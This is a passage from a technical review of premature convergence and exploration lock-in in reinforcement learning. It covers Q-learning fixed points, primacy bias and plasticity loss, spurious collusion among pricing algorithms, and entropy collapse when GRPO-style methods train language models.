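The first experiments used fitted codes in artificial tasks. Shi and colleagues fitted two codes, each with four features in two dimensions. E supplied 40% of the observations in the first code's data and 60% in the second's, while the count and values of each feature stayed the same. Both fits reached a loss of about 0.5802, close to the minimum of 0.58. Yet E was behind S by 0.496 in the first code and ahead by 1.496 in the second.

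They then trained neural networks with PPO on the three-feature task, with 100 runs per condition. Both branches remained in the training data throughout. With a two-dimensional representation, 96 of the 100 agents that began by choosing E 9.5% of the time ended up favouring S. All 100 agents that began at 86% ended up favouring E, and their average return was 0.131 higher than the first group's. With 64 dimensions and the same number of parameters, every agent ended up favouring E, regardless of its starting preference. This is good evidence that limited capacity and early preferences can together produce the trap, in a task designed to contain it. In larger versions of the task, with up to 64 features, more dimensions again raised returns, but the reversed ranking did not appear at every scale.

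A four-stage version tested whether access to neglected situations helps. In each pair of runs, one agent always started at the first stage, while the other started at random stages for a while and then went back to starting at the first. With two dimensions, the temporary random starts raised the average final return from 0.47 to 1.23, with an improvement in all 20 pairs. With 64 dimensions, they made almost no difference.

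However, the benefit was even larger when the experimenters froze the part of the network that encodes the features. The average return then rose from −0.33 to 1.07, because the agents learned to act better on the same encoding. So the result supports the idea that access to neglected states helps, but not specifically the claim that rearranging overlapping features produces the gain.

Results on public benchmarks have the same ambiguity:

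- **MiniGrid DoorKey**, where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Starting some episodes from later stages improved success and return in 11 of 12 comparisons, including five of six with frozen encoders.
- **DMControl**, a set of simulated robot tasks. Rebalancing replay across the phases of a task raised the return of TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, from 749 to 863 on one task and from 177 to 206 on another. On the second task, the same change lowered the return of soft actor-critic (SAC), a method without such a model, from 39.9 to 28.8.
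- **Crafter**, a survival game. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and trains its policy inside that model. Reserving 25% of the model's training weight for an equal split across stages of tool progress raised the average cumulative score from 7.83 to 8.43. All three pairs of runs improved.

Penalising overlap between representations, which targets the proposed cause more directly, had mixed effects. A light penalty raised SAC's return on the second robot task from 39.9 to 51.4, but a penalty ten times stronger cut TD-MPC2's from 177 to 103. On that task, a fivefold increase in TD-MPC2's existing entropy bonus, which rewards more varied behaviour, raised its return to 217, higher than with rebalanced replay. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the results on public tasks do not show whether reducing superposition caused the gains. How often the trap occurs in ordinary training is still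 unknown.

### Several resting points for approximate Q-learning

The three-feature analysis assumes that the network always finds the best fit. *Does DQN Learn?* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) studies a Q-learner that instead adjusts shared weights step by step. Epsilon stays constant, so the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. If the learner stored its values in a table, this would guarantee that it learned the optimal ones.

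For the mathematical analysis, they replaced the network with a weighted sum of features. Each greedy policy, combined with its epsilon of random choices, produces its own mix of data. As long as the greedy policy stays the same, the average update to the weights θ is proportional to

b − Aθ

where b and A depend on that mix. The updates therefore have a fixed target, the point where this expression is zero. If the target lies among the weights that produce the same greedy policy, the learner can settle there, even if the policy is poor. If the target lies elsewhere, the weights eventually cross into the region of another policy, and the target changes with the data.

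Gopalan and Thoppe showed this on a problem with two states, two actions and two weights, which can represent the optimal values exactly. Three runs started from the same weights, which gave a nearly optimal policy. One run converged to the optimal policy, one converged to an inferior policy, and one kept alternating between two inferior policies.

All three outcomes follow from the published numbers for this problem, which has four possible greedy policies. The optimal policy has its target in its own region, as does the policy that chooses correctly in the first state and wrongly in the second. The two policies that choose wrongly in the first state each have their target in the other's region, so the learner can keep moving back and forth between them.

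More generally, Gopalan and Thoppe proved that if the weights stay bounded, they approach a set where the averaged updates can keep them indefinitely. There can be several such sets, and some contain only poor policies. Changing the learning rates, the replay buffer's length or how often the learner refreshes its targets may affect which set a run reaches, but it does not change which sets are possible.

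They also ran a full deep Q-network on 100 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and ten actions. More than half of the runs ended with a worse greedy policy than the one given by the network's random initial weights, and about 20% ended with a significantly worse one. These frequencies don't carry over to tasks with more structure, such as Atari games. The runs also had a fixed budget, so some might have ended differently with more training. The experiment and the theory rule out a general guarantee that enough exploration will correct a network's mistakes.

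### Early data that later data no longer correct

A network can also fail to correct a mistake when it already has adequate data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) gave the name "primacy bias" to a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. Their experiments distinguish faults in the network from faults in the data unusually clearly.

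The first experiment used SAC to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. Normally, SAC updates its networks once per step. In the test condition, it collected 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on them, and then continued as usual. Even after almost a million further steps, the agent had not recovered.

The first experiment's training setup was unrealistic, so the second used a milder setting of nine updates per step. This agent also performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave all the data it had collected to an identical agent with fresh networks. The new agent learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The original agent had therefore collected good enough data, but its networks could no longer use that data.

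This failure is premature convergence but not lock-in in the strict sense, because the network can't learn from more trials of the neglected action, however many it gets. In practice, the failure can lead to lock-in. An agent that performs poorly visits fewer useful states, so its new data get worse, and eventually even a fresh network might not learn enough from them.

The remedy in the 2022 work was to reset the network's last layers, or the whole network for SAC, to random values at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps, and on harder tasks it often rose above its previous level. Emptying the buffer as well badly hurt performance, which fits the explanation that the stored data were sound.

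| Algorithm and benchmark | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen as images | 569 | 762 |

The scores are averages over the middle half of the results. The 95% intervals overlap for SAC but not for the other two algorithms. Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's performance.

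This problem can easily look like a lack of exploration. In one run, an agent trained with DrQ had to swing up a pole, with a reward only for success, and made no progress. Nikishin and colleagues examined its replay buffer and found that it had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts. It had explored enough to find the reward, but its value network had collapsed to a useless solution and did not learn from those successes.

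### Loss of plasticity

Researchers now usually treat the primacy bias as part of a wider problem called loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. *AltNet* (2025) uses this term and states that the precise cause is unknown, so it follows earlier work in using performance as a stand-in for plasticity. But poor performance alone doesn't show whether the network has stopped learning or the policy has stopped gathering useful data.

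*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) presents a theory in which two mechanisms cause the loss. It focuses on the one it considers less explored, a weakening of the gradients that drive learning, and proposes a method called Sample Weight Decay to counter it.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on three simulated control tasks with controlled amounts of noise in the observations and actions. Plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training, which agrees with the emphasis on early data in the 2022 experiments. Noise could speed up the loss in harder environments but help preserve plasticity in easier ones.

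Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with observation noise. Resets worked better alone than combined with layer normalisation, which controls the size of a network's internal signals, at every level of observation noise tested. In the hardest noisy settings, unstable value updates replaced gradual loss of plasticity as the main problem, which a method that only preserves plasticity would not address.

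Exploration may affect how well a network keeps learning. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) examined PPO in tasks with continuous actions, where the policy draws each action from a normal distribution. They found that the standard deviation of this distribution, which determines how widely the agent explores, significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses. If this holds more widely, a decay schedule influences both the data the network receives and its ability to learn from them.

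## Lock-in among competing pricing algorithms

When several sellers in a market use learning algorithms to set prices, each seller's profit depends on its rivals' prices, so one seller's exploration changes the rewards of the others. Economists have run many simulations of sellers that use Q-learning with decaying exploration, and these sellers often end up charging more than they would under ordinary competition. One explanation is that they lock in to high prices because they stop exploring before they learn that undercutting a rival is profitable.

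### The standard experiment

In the usual design, two sellers offer similar but not identical products. In each round, each chooses a price from a grid that runs from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium, at which neither seller can gain by changing only its own price. The monopoly price maximises their joint profit.

Each seller's Q-learner treats the previous round's prices as its state, so it keeps a separate value for every price after every pair of previous prices. It explores by epsilon-greedy, with

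epsilon = e^(−βt)

in round t, where β sets the speed of the decay. Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*, use the same schedule for sellers that sort their customers into segments.

Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, measure the result with a standard index:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

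It is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. One example uses their demand formula with a unit cost of 1, a product quality of 2 and a differentiation parameter of 0.25.

| Prices of sellers 1 and 2 | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 and 1.47 (competitive) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.92 and 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.66 and 1.92 (seller 1 undercuts) | 0.41 | 0.20 |

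If both sellers charge 1.70, each earns 0.30 and the index is about 0.7. At the monopoly price, either seller could earn more for at least one round by undercutting the other.

Exponential decay limits the data each seller collects. With 15 prices, there are 225 states and 3,375 values to learn. If β is 0.00001, a seller can expect 100,000 random choices over an unlimited run, or about 30 per value if they are spread evenly. Half of these choices come in the first 69,000 rounds, when the rival also chooses at random more than half the time. The seller therefore learns mostly what undercutting earns against a rival that often prices at random. After round one million, it can expect fewer than five more random choices.

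### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that Q-learners in this kind of market learn to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They concluded that the algorithms had learned to reward high prices and punish price cuts. Abada and Lambin (2023) instead attribute such prices to imperfect exploration.

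According to Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) in *Learning to Charge More*, Calvano and his co-authors later called the two possibilities genuine and spurious collusion. Collusion is genuine if a scheme of reward and punishment sustains the high prices, and spurious if the algorithms have merely failed to find the profitable price cut.

Only spurious collusion is lock-in, because the seller's low estimate of the value of undercutting reflects missing or outdated data. A seller that has learned that its rival punishes undercutting has a correct low estimate. In the example above, a seller that undercuts the monopoly price gains about 0.07 in that round, but if its rival responds by permanently charging the competitive price, the seller loses about 0.11 in every later round. Undercutting is then unprofitable for any seller with a discount factor above about 0.4.

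Prices alone can't distinguish collusion from lock-in, because sellers don't undercut each other in either case. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one seller to cut its price and found that the other retaliated by lowering its own. A lower price isn't conclusive evidence of collusion, though, because a locked-in seller may have no useful values for the state that follows an unfamiliar price cut, and may pick a price almost arbitrarily. Most prices on the grid are below the monopoly price, so an arbitrary choice can look like punishment.

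Conjeaud and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing how trained and untrained algorithms reacted to forced price cuts. They also varied how often the two sellers updated their prices simultaneously. Sellers that could see each other's current price showed signs of reward and punishment even when they updated at different times. Sellers that knew only the rival's average price since their own last update showed these signs only when most updates were simultaneous. These results are evidence of genuine collusion in some settings. However, Conjeaud and colleagues also cite Epivent and Lambin (2024), who found that algorithms punish price increases as well as cuts, even when they have learned prices below the competitive level. Punishing increases does nothing to keep prices high, so retaliation may not have the purpose that observers attribute to it.

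Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) tested the role of feedback by comparing algorithms that update their estimate for only the price they charged with algorithms that also update their estimates for the other prices, using the profits those prices would have earned. According to Chica and colleagues, the first kind could sustain prices close to the monopoly level, while the second priced competitively. Like the bee experiments with full feedback, this comparison isolates the missing data as a cause. However, these algorithms had no memory of past prices, so they couldn't have learned to punish a price cut, and the result doesn't show what happens among sellers that do remember.

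*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) describes work by Banchio and Mantegazza in which Q-learners without memory, exploring at a constant rate, cooperate when that rate is low but not when it is too high. In Conjeaud's own simulations, such learners alternate between cooperation and competition. If one seller explores more than the other, it learns sooner that undercutting is profitable and gains while its rival still cooperates. When each seller chooses the exploration rate that is best for itself, both therefore explore more than would maximise their joint profit, but they still earn more than under ordinary competition.

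Cooperation without memory also depends on timing. Conjeaud and colleagues found that it disappears when the sellers rarely update at the same moment.

The answer may depend on how long exploration lasts. Chica and colleagues point out that after long exploration, the sellers have revised their estimates of the value of undercutting many times, so a low estimate is more likely to reflect learned punishment. After short exploration, a low estimate may only reflect a lack of trials.

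### Two learners that cannot see each other

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies two bandit learners that repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma. Each chooses a high price H or a low price L and sees only its own reward. Neither has any knowledge of its rival, which rules out punishment and leaves only the effects of exploration.

| Own choice | Reward if the rival plays H | Reward if the rival plays L |
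|---|---|---|
| H | β | 0 |
| L | 1 | γ |

Here β and γ are payoffs, with 1 > β > γ > 0. Whatever the rival does, a learner earns more from L than from H, but both learners earn more if both play H than if both play L.

Each learner compares the average rewards of its two actions. Let h be the share of its H rounds in which the rival also played H, and l the share of its L rounds in which the rival also played L. Its averages are βh for H and 1 − (1 − γ)l for L, so it prefers H when

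βh + (1 − γ)l > 1

Douglas and colleagues call h and l "synchronicity". If the two learners' choices are uncorrelated, H never averages more than L, whatever the payoffs. For example, if the rival plays H with a fixed probability q, H averages βq and L averages q + γ(1 − q), which is always higher.

This is why learners with a constant epsilon never lock in here. Suppose β is 0.9, γ is 0.1, epsilon is 0.1 and both learners currently prefer H. Each plays H in 95% of rounds, independently of the other. New tries of H then average 0.855 and new tries of L average 0.955, so the average for L eventually overtakes that for H. If both prefer L, new tries average 0.045 for H and 0.145 for L, so both keep preferring L. Douglas and colleagues proved that for any constant epsilon above zero, both learners end up preferring L.

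The proof gives no useful time limit. Suppose epsilon is 0.01, both learners prefer H, and each has averaged 0.2 over 1,000 earlier rounds of L. With the same payoffs, L takes about 1.4 million rounds to reach the higher average, because the old rewards keep its average low and the learners rarely try it again.

The result also seems to conflict with the cooperation that Banchio and Mantegazza found at low constant exploration rates. A likely reason is that their Q-learners have a constant learning rate, so the estimates keep fluctuating with recent rewards, while these bandit learners average all their past rewards.

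An exploration floor isn't enough if the learners explore at the same times. In a counterexample by Douglas and colleagues, both learners play H with probability 0.99 in even rounds and 0.51 in odd rounds, so each action always has a probability of at least 1%. But their choices are correlated because the probabilities rise and fall together. With payoffs of 0.9 and 0.1, H averages about 0.74 and L about 0.57.

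### Why slower decay can make lock-in more likely

Douglas and colleagues then let exploration decay, with epsilon = η^t in round t. They simulated many combinations of payoffs at three decay rates, with 30 trials of 10,000 rounds per setting. Some trials ended with both learners preferring H and others with both preferring L. Both usually preferred H when γ/β was below about 1/4.

The origin of that threshold is easiest to follow with numbers. Let η be 0.999, β 0.9 and γ 0.1. In a typical run:

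1. Both learners choose almost at random at first. H averages about 0.45 and L about 0.55, so both prefer L.
2. As epsilon falls, both play L in most rounds. Each now rarely meets a rival playing H, so L's average sinks towards 0.1.
3. H's average sinks more slowly, towards 0.225, because the learners try it less and less and the early tries keep most of the weight.
4. Around round 2,700, L's average falls below H's. A learner that switches alone earns 0 and soon returns to L, but if both play H in the same round, each earns 0.9 and H's average rises.
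5. From then on, each learner can expect only about 33 more random tries of L. They pay nearly 1 each, but they hardly move an average of more than 2,000 earlier rewards.

The figure of 0.225 is a quarter of β. A learner that prefers L tries H in round t with probability η^t/2, and both learners try it with probability η^(2t)/4. Over the whole run, the rival also plays H in a share 1/(2(1 + η)) of the learner's tries, which is close to 1/4 when decay is slow. H therefore averages about β/4, while L's average approaches γ. Early competition drives L's average down, which causes the later collusion.

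Slower decay doesn't change this threshold much, but it makes the outcome more predictable. The table shows the probability that H ends up with the higher average, calculated using an approximation by Douglas and colleagues.

| γ/β | η = 0.99 (about 50 tries of H) | η = 0.999 (about 500 tries of H) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | over 99% |
| 0.3 | 21% | under 1% |

Ten times as much exploration makes lock-in almost certain in the first row and nearly eliminates it in the second. The additional tries reduce random error in H's average, but they are still made against a rival whose behaviour is changing.

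The result depends on averaging all past rewards. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, observes that Q-learners without memory don't sustain collusion when exploration vanishes. With a constant learning rate, a learner's value for H depends mainly on the last few times it played H, when its rival was usually playing L.

In explore-then-commit, both learners choose at random for a fixed number of rounds, then commit permanently to the action with the higher average. More random rounds bring h and l closer to 1/2, where L has the higher average for any payoffs. With payoffs of 0.9 and 0.1, the chance that both commit to H is about 13% after 100 random rounds and 0.02% after 1,000, using a normal approximation. Douglas and colleagues proved that this chance falls exponentially with the length of the exploration phase.

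This success depends on the commitment. After a long exploration phase, L averages 0.55 and H averages 0.45. If the learners kept updating while both played L, L's average would fall below 0.45 and they could still switch to H.

Two learners that use the same deterministic algorithm start with identical histories, so they always choose the same action and receive the same reward. They observe a reward of β when both play H and γ when both play L, but they never observe L played against H. Douglas and colleagues proved that such a pair always ends up preferring H, as long as the algorithm tries each action at least once.

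The most important example is the UCB1 family of algorithms, which do well when they learn alone. Small differences between two competing learners make collusion less common but do not eliminate it. When the two had different exploration settings, 41.3% of 73,000 simulated runs ended in collusion. When they had the same settings but one started up to 99 rounds earlier, 37.7% of 71,000 runs did.

Douglas and colleagues also simulated a richer pricing game with 100 possible prices and 100,000 rounds. Epsilon-greedy with a constant epsilon learned prices near the competitive level, and with a decaying epsilon it generally learned higher ones. UCB learned the highest available price when demand had no noise. Adding noise made the learned prices vary more and generally lowered UCB's.

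### How a price becomes permanent

These simulations show how often learners settle on high prices, but not why nothing dislodges them. Chica and colleagues answered this for Q-learners that remember the last round's prices, explore by softmax until a deadline and then act greedily. They proved that all sellers charge a given high price forever after the deadline if two conditions hold for each of them:

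- **Ranking:** the high price has the highest value, both in the state where exploration ends and in the state where everyone has just charged the high price.
- **Level:** in the second of these states, no other price has a value above π/(1 − δ), where π is the seller's profit per round at the high price and δ is its discount.

The level condition is needed because the value of the high price keeps changing after the deadline. It converges to π/(1 − δ), what the seller earns by charging that price forever. If it started too high, it could fall below the value of another price, and the seller would switch. When both conditions hold, the order of the values never changes, and the seller never revises its values for undercutting.

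Even without a fixed deadline, exploration ends at some finite time with probability 1 if epsilon decays fast enough, and the same result applies from then on.

Chica and colleagues also showed that sellers can reach these conditions from a table in which every value is zero. They considered a single path on which every seller happens to draw the high price in every round of exploration. Each draw raises the value of that price and makes the next draw more likely, while the values of all other prices stay at zero. The probability of lock-in is then at least the product, over all sellers and exploration rounds, of

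1 / (1 + m·e^(−yₜ/τ))

Here m is the number of other prices and τ is the temperature. With a constant learning rate α, y₁ is zero and, from the second round on,

yₜ = π/(1 − δ) · [1 − (1 − α(1 − δ))^(t − 2)]

Suppose two sellers each have two prices, a profit of 1 at the high price, a discount factor of 0.9, and a learning rate and temperature of 0.1. As long as both keep drawing the high price, each seller's probability of drawing it is 50% in the first two rounds, then 73%, 88% and 95%, and nearly 100% after about ten rounds. The probability that both sellers draw the high price in every round is about 2.2% for any exploration phase of realistic length.

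The bound falls quickly in less favourable cases. It is about one in 100 million with 15 prices, and about one in a billion with two prices, a temperature of 1 and about 100 rounds of exploration. Chica and colleagues call the bound crude because it counts only one of many paths to lock-in. The bound proves that lock-in is possible but does not estimate how common it is.

Sellers can also lock in to a high price without any luck during exploration. If the initial values are random and the sellers learn very little before the deadline, a high price that happens to start with a clearly higher value than the others can remain the highest-valued.

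The proof works for any price that gives every seller a positive profit, so the competitive price can lock in the same way. Two identical markets can therefore end up with different prices because of chance events during exploration. If the competitive price gives each seller a profit of 0.5 in the two-price example, the bound is about 0.4%. The bound for the high price is higher, but this doesn't prove that high prices are more likely, because the true probabilities may be in a different order.

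The collusion is spurious on the path used in the proof. Each seller's values remain zero in every state where someone has just undercut, so the seller has learned no punishment, and a regulator who looks only for punishment could miss the problem. Chica and colleagues note that someone with access to the learned values can at least check the two conditions. Audits based on logged data are another proposal.

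Data from real markets fit this account. Chica and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), in which pricing software raised margins only where a station had competitors. But the data don't show how the algorithms learned, so they can't confirm the account.

### A mistake that pays both sellers

In the prisoner's dilemma example, each learner earns about 0.9 per round by the end, compared with 0.1 if both had settled on L. However, each learner underestimates what it would earn by switching to L while its rival keeps playing H. After 10,000 rounds, its estimate for L is about 0.25, although the actual payoff would be 1.

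By that standard, H is the inferior action, and the learner is locked in. If it were forced to play L for about another 10,000 rounds while the rival continued to prefer H, its average for L would overtake its average for H and it would switch. But if both learners corrected the error, both would end up playing L and earn far less, so the cost of the error falls on customers.

Chica and colleagues relate this to the self-confirming equilibrium, a game-theory concept in which players' beliefs are correct about what they observe but may be wrong about what they don't. The same lack of data can trap a single seller, as in Rothschild's 1974 model of price experimentation. But a single learner in a fixed environment never gains on average from ranking its actions wrongly.

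Several other findings don't carry over either when each arm's average reward is fixed. Old and new samples then measure the same thing, so slower decay gives the learner more relevant data. UCB's systematic exploration also finds the best arm, because the rewards don't depend on what another learner is doing at the same time.

The contrast is less sharp if a single learner's actions change its environment. Compte describes "Q-traps", in which an agent's estimates favour actions that keep a hidden state of the environment unrewarding. An occasional exploratory action doesn't change that state long enough to reveal the benefit. More exploration combined with faster learning may free the agent, but it can also lower its average reward and send it back into the trap sooner. Two learners can leave such a trap only by experimenting at the same time, which becomes very rare as exploration decays.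 If each independently tries the neglected action in 1% of rounds, both try it together in only one round in 10,000.

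## Loss of exploration in deep reinforcement learning and language-model training

In the pricing simulations, a single setting controls how much each seller explores, and it shrinks at a known rate. Training a large neural network usually involves several sources of randomness, and some of them shrink even though nobody scheduled it.

### What shrinks during training

The best-known decay schedule in deep reinforcement learning comes from the deep Q-network for Atari games that Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2015. Epsilon fell linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed at 0.1. Because of this floor, in games that use all 18 joystick actions, the network tried each action in at least 0.56% of its decisions for the rest of training.

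Policy-gradient systems have no epsilon, so their designers often encourage exploration by adding an entropy bonus to the training objective. The bonus is the policy's entropy multiplied by a small coefficient, and it slightly favours more varied behaviour. It weakens if the designer lowers the coefficient over time, and the reward can outweigh it even if the coefficient stays constant.

In a language model, an action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model explores by drawing tokens at random according to the probabilities it assigns them. As in softmax exploration, a lower temperature makes unlikely choices rarer. If there are only two possible tokens and one has a probability of 1% at temperature 1, its probability falls to 0.14% at temperature 0.7.

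A designer can also exclude unlikely tokens from sampling altogether. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a research agent at temperature 1 but with a "top-p" of 0.9, which limits each draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Once a single token's probability reaches 0.9, the agent always draws that token at that point, although the policy may still give the alternatives a combined probability of up to 10%.

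The learning rate often shrinks along with the exploration settings. It is not a source of exploration, but a lower rate means that a late discovery changes the policy less. Policy entropy can fall even when all these settings stay constant, just as exploration can decline in simpler policy-gradient learners.

### Where the mistaken estimate is stored

Much of the recent work concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For example, a language model writes an answer to a maths problem, and a program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

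PPO trains a policy together with a critic, a value network that estimates the expected reward from each partial answer. It uses these estimates to calculate each token's advantage, which measures how much better than expected the answer went after that token. The usual calculation relies partly on the critic's estimates for later points in the answer, so if the critic underrates an unfamiliar line of reasoning, the tokens that lead into it get too low an advantage. The policy then follows that line of reasoning less often, which leaves less data for correcting the critic.

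GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) does without a critic, as Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and answer i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, and each of the others gets −0.26. GRPO retains nothing from earlier rewards except the changes they made to the model, so a mistaken estimate can only take the form of a good answer with too low a probability. The forced-trials test for lock-in still works, because forcing the model to produce that answer would earn a reward and make the answer more likely.

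### Good answers that a group does not contain

If a correct answer has probability 0.001 and the model samples a group of 16 answers, the chance that the correct answer is absent is 0.999¹⁶, or 98.4%. Training on such a group does not directly reinforce that answer.

| Probability of the answer | Missing from a group of 8 | Missing from a group of 16 | Missing from a group of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
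| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.0001% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 28% |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 88% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.7% |

At a probability of 0.001, a training run would have to use the problem about 63 times, on average, before a group of 16 contained the answer, but it may use each problem only a few times.

In GRPO, if all the answers in a group are wrong, they have equal rewards, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If only some are correct, those gain probability, and an answer that wasn't sampled usually loses a little because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the model's usual method solves a kind of problem 60% of the time, and a method it almost never uses would solve it 95% of the time. Most groups then contain several correct answers from the usual method, which GRPO reinforces, and no attempts that use the better one.

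Groups with equal rewards also help protect against lock-in. A GRPO learner doesn't commit further to an answer when it repeats that answer throughout a group, unlike learners with a high committal rate. It commits through groups in which some answers earn higher rewards than others.

The missing answer can still become more likely indirectly. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so success on an easier problem may raise the probability of a useful step in a harder one. The arithmetic covers one problem in isolation, so it doesn't prove that the model will never solve that problem.

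### Why entropy falls without a schedule

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) defines a language model's policy entropy as the average, over the tokens in its sampled answers, of

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. With two possible tokens, H is 0.69 if they are equally likely, 0.33 if their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0.06 if they are 99% and 1%.

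Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. A reward that raises the likelier token to 95% lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.20 nats, while a reward that raises the other token to 20% increases it to 0.50. So entropy falls when the tokens that earn above-average reward are mostly those that were already likely. Cui and colleagues (2025) expressed this as a covariance between a token's log-probability and the size of its update. According to *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, Cui and colleagues found that this covariance stayed positive throughout training with PPO, GRPO and two other algorithms.

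Chen and colleagues give an approximate rule for how rewarding a token changes the policy's entropy, H. If the token has probability p, rewarding it lowers the entropy when −ln p is below H and raises it when −ln p is above H. At an entropy of 0.33, the threshold is a probability of about 72%. Penalising a token has the opposite effect, so it spreads the policy out if the token is likely and concentrates it if the token is unlikely.

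The clipping rule in PPO and GRPO adds to the problem. Under this rule, training usually stops pushing a token's probability up once it has grown by 20% since the model wrote the answers. A token at 0.8 can reach 0.96 in one round of updates, but a token at 0.001 only gets to about 0.0012. At that rate, the rarer token needs about 35 rounds to reach 0.5, and it has to appear in a rewarded answer each time. A variant called Clip-Higher raises the upper limit, and with a limit of 28% the same token needs about 26 rounds.

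Chen and colleagues widen the limit for rare tokens and narrow it for common ones, then vary the limits during training to control the entropy. One schedule keeps entropy between 20% of its initial value and a ceiling that falls steadily to that level, so in effect the designer again sets how quickly exploration decays. They report better results on several benchmarks.

### Does falling entropy limit performance?

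Cui and colleagues fitted a curve to the relation between entropy and performance. In the form that Chen and colleagues give, it is

R = −a · exp(H) + b

where R is performance and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. If a model starts with an entropy of 0.6, the curve implies that it has made 87% of its possible gain by the time entropy reaches 0.1. A model that quickly loses its entropy would therefore soon have little left to gain.

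Chen and colleagues also cite Shen's (2025) result that, without entropy control, the size of the performance gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy. This explains why learning slows as entropy approaches zero. But the bound also applies to a model that has already found the best answers, so it isn't evidence that training stopped too early.

Some experiments suggest that preserving entropy improves the outcome. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared entropy coefficients of 0.001 and 0.005 in two preliminary runs. The larger coefficient prevented entropy collapse more effectively and gave better test results.

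Entropy bonuses gave no lasting benefit in a later experiment by Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), reported in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They trained the 8-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-8B in three runs, using plain GRPO, GRPO with an entropy bonus added to the objective, and GRPO with the bonus added to the reward. After 500 steps, they removed both bonuses and continued for another 500. Both bonuses had raised the entropy, but neither run reached a higher plateau than plain GRPO, and both lagged behind it at first.

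The two findings are compatible, because the Skywork bonus was part of the training objective, while the other bonuses ended halfway through training. Jia and colleagues tested whether early variety has a lasting effect, using one run per condition, and they accept that entropy may play a causal role in other interventions. They also warn that the familiar pattern of accuracy levelling off as entropy falls comes from averages over many runs. Individual methods in their experiments followed quite different entropy curves.

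### Plateaus that depend on the algorithm

Jia and colleagues distinguish natural convergence from premature convergence caused by the algorithm. As an example of premature convergence, they cite a scaling study in which two algorithms had higher fitted ceilings than a third.

Their explanation concerns how strongly training sharpens the policy. Many algorithms maximise the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a reference model. For two answers whose rewards differ by d, the ideal policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's odds by e^κ, where

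κ = d/β

With d = 1 and β = 0.001, κ is 1,000, so the ideal policy almost never gives the lower-reward answer. In three runs with κ at 5,000, 2,000 and 200, a larger κ made performance level off earlier. But a smaller κ also lowered final performance, so slowing the process down did not solve the problem.

Their remedy, reward budgeting, divides a total reward of 1 among the correct answers in a group. The table compares the resulting advantages with GRPO's for groups of eight answers.

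| Correct answers | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong | Reward budgeting: correct | Reward budgeting: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.02 | −0.13 |

GRPO separates right from wrong answers by the same amount when seven of eight are correct as when only one is. Reward budgeting shrinks the gap to 1/k when k answers are correct, so easy problems soon stop sharpening the policy.

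For rewards of 0 or 1, Jia and colleagues proved that the average update, before clipping, maximises

Σ [1 − (1 − x)^m] / m, summed over m from 1 to G − 1

where x is the model's chance of solving the problem and G is the group size. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds, often called pass@m. With groups of eight, a small increase in x counts about seven times as much as under the plain expected reward when x is near zero, twice as much when x is 0.5, and 1.1 times as much when x is 0.9.

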